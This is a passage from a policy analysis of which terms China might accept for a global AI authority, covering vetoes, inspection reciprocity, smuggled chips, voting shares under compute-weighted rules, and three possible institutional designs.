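| Senior posts for Chinese officials | Inference from past conduct | Tradable |
| Headquarters outside the United States | Conjecture | Firm, but the choice of city is tradable |
| Relief from chip controls | Stated policy as a demand, conjecture as a condition of joining | Tradable |
| The same inspection rules for both powers | Inference from past conduct | Firm |
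| Limits on foreign intelligence | Inference from past conduct | Tradable |
| No foreign-controlled devices in chips | Inference from past conduct | Firm on who controls them, tradable on design |
| Exclusion of military AI | Inference from past conduct | Mostly firm |
| Benefits for developing countries | Stated policy | Firm in principle, tradable in amount |
| No recognition of Taiwan as a state | Stated policy | Firm |

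The State Council Information Office wrote in its June 2026 white paper that the UN's role "can only be reinforced, not weakened". An AI authority's link to the UN could still be loose, since China founded WAICO outside the UN. One possible model is the IAEA, an independent organisation that reports to the General Assembly and can refer violations to the Security Council. That arrangement would suit China, which could veto UN sanctions if inspectors accused it of cheating.

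China has no consistent principle about vetoes. It holds a veto at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank but agreed that no member should have one at the New Development Bank. It accepted the American veto at the IMF when it joined in 1980, but it was then a poor country entering an established institution. In a new body, it would probably insist that either both China and the United States have a veto or neither does. If both had one, they would be exercising the "dominance by a few countries" that the white paper condemns, but China already accepts that contradiction in the Security Council.

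Senior posts are easier to trade. In 2011 China supported a French candidate to head the IMF, and a Chinese official received a newly created post as deputy. At an AI agency, the most valuable job might be running the inspections, and Beijing could reasonably give up the top post for a share in running them.

The evidence is more limited on where China would want the headquarters. The two banks and WAICO are all based in Beijing or Shanghai, but China also works with arms-control agencies in Vienna and The Hague. China would have good reason to reject an American city, because Washington could deny visas to Chinese inspectors and apply its export rules to the staff, as it did to the IEEE. China would probably propose Shanghai first and accept Geneva as a compromise.

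#### Inspection, intelligence and devices

No arms-control treaty that China joined placed heavier inspection duties on it than on the United States. According to aisafetychina's summary of her views, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University makes reciprocity her first condition for cooperation on AI. She supports exchanging incident reports and evaluation methods, but says China would not accept a compliance system defined by the United States alone.

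Equal treatment is hard to define when the United States and China have such different amounts of computing hardware. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production data that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Suppose the United States had 70 large clusters and China had ten of the same size. If inspectors made ten visits a year to each country, they could see every Chinese cluster but only one American cluster in seven. If they had to visit every cluster, seven-eighths of their work would be in the United States. Both rules treat the countries equally in a sense, but Beijing would prefer the second.

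Smuggled chips complicate inspection further. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. Its estimates range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Because declaring these chips could expose companies to American penalties, China might ask for an amnesty, or for a rule that the agency could not share declarations with export-control officials. This is conjecture, but without such protection Chinese companies would have a strong reason to hide the chips.

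China has compromised before on the use of foreign intelligence. After the *Yinhe* affair, it tried to keep such intelligence out of the nuclear test ban, but it settled for accepting technical evidence and raising the number of votes needed for an inspection. An AI agency would badly need such evidence because a hidden data centre does not produce seismic waves like those of a nuclear test. Beijing would probably bargain over which members could examine the evidence and how many would have to find it convincing.

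China would be less flexible about who controls any metering devices in the chips. Its dispute with Nvidia over suspected tracking functions suggests that it would refuse one whose signals American officials could secretly read. It could accept one that engineers from several countries had designed and tried to defeat, as Chinese and Western scientists proposed at Venice in 2024. Using only Chinese chips would not solve the problem soon, as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

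It remains unclear whether inspections would cover the armed forces. China supported a UN resolution, a UN panel and WAICO's founding agreement, all of which exclude military AI, and the United States would probably want an agency with inspectors to exclude it too. A complete exclusion would let either government train a forbidden model at a military site. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better solution. It opens military sites to inspectors but lets the host cover unrelated equipment. Separate agreements could still deal with military uses of finished models. A Tsinghua CISS commentary calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and recommends that the two powers agree on red lines instead.

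#### Chips, development and Taiwan

China objects to American chip controls in almost every forum, but it might still join an agency while they remain in place. Access to the chips the US now offers may also be worth less to Beijing than American officials once assumed. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a study by an American think tank, estimated that Washington's January 2026 rule on the H200 could allow sales of up to a million chips. In November, Bessent said that China had ordered few of them while it tried to build its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne.

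Beijing might care more about controls on memory chips and chipmaking machines. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's output could fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028 without foreign memory. Washington would be especially reluctant to give up these controls because they limit what China can make for itself. The two sides could settle for a smaller concession, such as a promise not to impose new restrictions on members whose inspections find no violations.

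Beijing would also need the authority to provide benefits it could show developing countries. It has promised them training and better access to AI since 2023, and WAICO's members expect both. How much of each the authority provides would be negotiable. Chinese companies could supply much of the equipment, so a fund for poor countries might cost China little and win those companies customers.

Beijing would not accept any arrangement that treated Taiwan as a state, but an agency could hardly leave Taiwan out, because TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip there. The IAEA has dealt with the same problem since 1971, when it stopped recognising the government in Taipei. It still inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an agreement that includes the United States, and the inspections continued after China joined the IAEA in 1984. An AI agency could copy this arrangement, or deal with TSMC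 as a company, provided that Beijing did not insist on representing the factories.

Disputes over Taiwan could also interrupt the agency's work after it began. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing channel that draws on the two countries' military talks about safety at sea. They think such talks can last if they are regular, narrow in scope and useful to both sides. But China cancelled a round of the maritime talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to the island. An inspection system would need rules to keep inspectors on site during such disputes.

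### Who could block a decision

If the agency gave each member votes in proportion to its compute, the United States would have 72 per cent of the votes, China 10 per cent and all other countries together 18 per cent, based on Epoch AI's figures. As at the IMF, a member or group could block a decision if the remaining votes fell short of the required majority.

| Majority required | Votes needed to block | United States alone (72%) | China alone (10%) | China with other countries |
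|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | More than 15% | Yes | No | Yes, with more than 5 of the others' 18 points |
| 75% | More than 25% | Yes | No | Yes, with more than 15 of the others' 18 points |
| 67% | More than 33% | Yes | No | No, even with all 18 points |

Under the lowest threshold, China would be worse off than at the IMF because the United States could pass a decision without any other country's support. Under the 85 per cent rule, the United States would need another 13 percentage points of the vote, which it could find without China. China could block a decision only by winning over other countries with data centres, many of which are American allies.

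A small change in the estimate could decide whether China has a veto. If China had the 15 per cent that Epoch AI estimated for May 2025, all other countries would have exactly the 85 per cent required, and China would narrowly miss a veto. Smuggling and new data centres could raise its share enough to give it one. Governments would therefore argue over how to count chips before they agreed on anything else.

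Negotiators could also set the voting shares directly. If the United States and China each had 20 per cent and other members shared 60 per cent, either power could on its own block a decision that required 85 per cent, but not one that required 75 per cent. The agency might use the higher threshold to amend its charter and the lower one to approve its budget.

If each of the UN's 193 members had one vote and a decision needed two-thirds of them, 129 would have to agree and 65 could block it. WAICO's 38 members would need 27 more countries to block a decision, even if they all voted with China. The 78 states that supported China's 2021 resolution on export controls would have been enough to block one, while the 53 that opposed it, including the United States, would have been twelve short.

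Abstentions can change this result. In the 2021 vote, 131 states voted for or against the resolution. If the two-thirds rule had counted only those states, 44 votes would have been enough to block it, and its opponents would have defeated it. WAICO's members would still have been six votes short of blocking it. Equal votes would therefore give neither great power a secure veto. Washington, which expects a veto at the IMF and has one in the Security Council, would be unlikely to accept equal votes.

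### When China invests, holds up or free-rides

Votes matter less if a country gains nothing by joining. Kastner, Pearson and Rector (2016) argue in *Invest, Hold Up, or Accept?* that whether China contributes to an international regime, meaning a set of shared rules and the institutions that support them, depends on the circumstances of each issue. Alastair Iain Johnston and Ann Kent, by contrast, emphasised reputation and learning to explain why China joined arms-control agreements.

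The theory begins with outside options, meaning what each side could do if it did not support the regime. If China's options are poor compared with those of the established powers, it invests in the regime to keep it working. If its options are good, its behaviour depends on whether the regime can succeed without it. When others can manage alone, China accepts their rules but free-rides. When they need China, it can withhold its support until they offer better terms.

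*China's Strategic Multilateralism* (2018), by Kastner and his two co-authors, extends the argument. It concludes that in Central Asia, China moved from acceptance to investment, helping to found a regional security organisation. On nuclear proliferation, China mostly accepted existing arrangements but invested in dealing with North Korea. On finance, it moved from acceptance to hold-up, and on climate from hold-up to investment.

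The climate talks are a useful comparison for AI because they also raised the issue of outside checks on states. At Copenhagen in 2009, China was the world's largest emitter, so no agreement could work without it. It resisted international verification of its emission cuts and settled for "international consultations and analysis" that respected national sovereignty. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, it accepted regular reports and expert reviews, but the treaty requires these to be non-intrusive and non-punitive. China had begun to invest in the climate regime, but it had not accepted checks as intrusive as foreign inspections of data centres would be.

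The theory predicts that China's behaviour on AI will vary by activity. China can free-ride on published safety research, since its companies can use foreign testing methods without helping to pay for them. It has reason to invest in training and development projects, where it wants influence and can offer technology. An agency would need China for binding limits, so China is well placed for hold-up and could demand votes, chips or a softer inspection rule in return for joining.

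China's bargaining power depends on how its leaders view the alternative to an agreement. If they think Chinese companies can stay a few months behind and copy American advances, they lose little by waiting. If they expect the hardware gap to grow, or fear that an American company could lose control of a model, going without an agreement looks much worse. An agreement that stopped both countries at the same level of training would then appeal to Beijing even with few concessions. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruption in semiconductor supply.

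By the same reasoning, the United States could hold up an agreement. It has most of the compute, and many of its officials expect to win the race, so going without an agreement looks good to them unless they also think the race could end in disaster. The theory gives no way to measure that fear. This is a serious limitation for AI because governments disagree about how likely a loss of control is, whereas they knew roughly what a nuclear explosion or a rise in emissions would do.

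China can also improve its alternatives to a global authority. *China's approach to global economic governance* (Wang and Sampson, 2021) describes how China works in multilateral institutions while keeping bilateral and regional arrangements it can turn to if those institutions disappoint it. WAICO gives it such an alternative for development and standards, but would not replace an agreement on extreme risks, because the United States is not a member.

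### Three designs

A US-led coalition that used access to chips as leverage would meet few of Beijing's likely terms. It would have no link to the UN, and the United States would both control the reward for joining and have the most influence over the rules. China would probably refuse to join. It might follow some rules informally in return for memory chips or machines, but a similar bargain it made with Washington over missile exports did not last.

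The coalition has leverage over China, but how much is uncertain. China needs foreign memory chips, yet its companies ordered few H200 chips when Washington let them apply, and Beijing could answer new pressure with controls on rare earths. The coalition might still slow Chinese AI without China's consent, but it would then be containing China rather than inspecting it, and Beijing could cite this as proof of its complaint about exclusive groups.

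Washington has previously shared control of a technology in which it led. According to Forethought, the United States could have built the first international satellite communications system alone but created an organisation, Intelsat, to gain wider support. Under the interim rules, important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, so the Americans needed some European backing. After 60 days without agreement, the additional requirement fell to 8.5 per cent, and Europe could no longer block the decision. The Soviet Union and its allies set up their own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. A US-led AI forum with similar rules could attract allies, but China would have the same reason to stay with WAICO as the Soviet Union had to set up Intersputnik.

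A treaty agency under the UN would fit China's stated policy much better. Beijing would almost certainly take part in the negotiations and could accept a governing board modelled on the IAEA's, which reserves some seats for members with advanced nuclear technology. The IAEA's board elects the director by a two-thirds majority. Under that rule, no great power would have a veto, but twelve members of a 35-member board could block a candidate, so China would need eleven partners to do so.

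Negotiators would find inspections harder to agree on than principles. China could hold out over who may order an inspection, as it did in the test-ban talks, and many other governments would have their own objections. Like the test-ban treaty, the agreement could then go decades without the ratifications it needed while AI kept improving. Negotiators would also have to overcome Washington's refusal to give the UN authority over AI.

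The most promising design for actual limits is a US–China core that other countries could join later. The Berkeley draft treaty starts this way, with a two-member council. Each power would have a veto and face the same inspections, which would meet two of Beijing's firmest terms. The shared testing methods that Bessent described could be a first step, since inspectors cannot enforce a limit until both governments agree on how to measure a model's capabilities.

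This design conflicts with what China has told developing countries. In aisafetychina's summary, Cai warns that AI governance must not become a closed club of technological powers. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank in Beijing, argues that only China and the United States have the capacity to drive an effective framework. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua suggests a way to reconcile these views in the case of nuclear weapons. He would extend the promise of human control to Britain, France and Russia, then take it to the UN.

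If a small group of states founded a global AI authority, they could fix in advance the date and terms on which other states would gain votes. Those other states would have reason to ask for this guarantee, because Beijing may oppose a closed club less strongly once it is a member. China accepted privileges for itself at the New Development Bank and under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

An authority that started with only the United States and China would be easier to set up than a UN agency, but also easier to break. A crisis over Taiwan could stop it overnight, Congress could refuse to approve it, or a later president could withdraw. Bringing in other governments early, with their own inspectors and a share of the evidence, would give both powers more to lose from a sudden exit.

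### Grievance, regime security or catching up

All these terms rest on the assumption that China's complaint about American power is an important reason for its behaviour, but the complaint might instead be a respectable way to defend other interests. One is the Communist Party's hold on power. Inspectors who examined a model's training data or records of its use could learn how the Party censors information and watches its critics. Another is catching up technologically, since a country that is behind in chips has good reason to call for equal access, whatever it thinks about hegemony.

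China's past conduct partly supports the catch-up explanation. It finished its nuclear tests before signing the test ban, and it has copied American export controls in fields where it leads. Grievance better explains other choices, such as the bargaining over intelligence after the *Yinhe* incident and the equal votes at the New Development Bank. China's membership in the Chemical Weapons Convention is evidence against a general fear of inspectors, though a chemical plant holds fewer political secrets than an AI company that stores millions of users' chatbot conversations.

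Grievance, regime security and a wish to hide its progress could all contribute to Beijing's resistance to intrusive inspections, and officials in different ministries may weigh them differently. But these explanations lead to different predictions about what China would do if other governments changed their offer. Suppose the agency had no American veto, a headquarters in a neutral country, and monitoring devices that China and the United States had both helped to design. If grievance were the main obstacle, Beijing should accept intrusive inspections on those terms. If it still refused, regime security or a wish to hide its progress would be the more likely reason.

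The kind of access Beijing refused would help show whether it wanted to protect the Party's control or to catch up in secret. A government worried about the Party's control would probably accept a count of its chips but resist inspection of training data, censorship filters or users' conversations. If it was trying to catch up in secret, it would probably resist the count too, because that would reveal how far behind it was and how many chips it had smuggled.

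An offer to join a US-led body that provided plenty of advanced chips but few votes would also test China's motives. China should be tempted if it mainly wants to catch up, and should refuse if it objects to American control. The small number of H200 orders is weak evidence of such an objection, because a government that wanted to catch up by building its own chip industry would also discourage purchases from Nvidia.

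If China draws level with the United States, its behaviour then would be more revealing. The case that its grievances are sincere would be much stronger if it still supported equal access and outside checks when they limited Chinese companies more than American ones. Beijing could provide some evidence sooner by inviting inspectors from Brazil or Indonesia, both WAICO members, to examine a large Chinese data centre. Such a visit would give the United States no new power over China, so concern about American hegemony would be a poor reason to refuse it.
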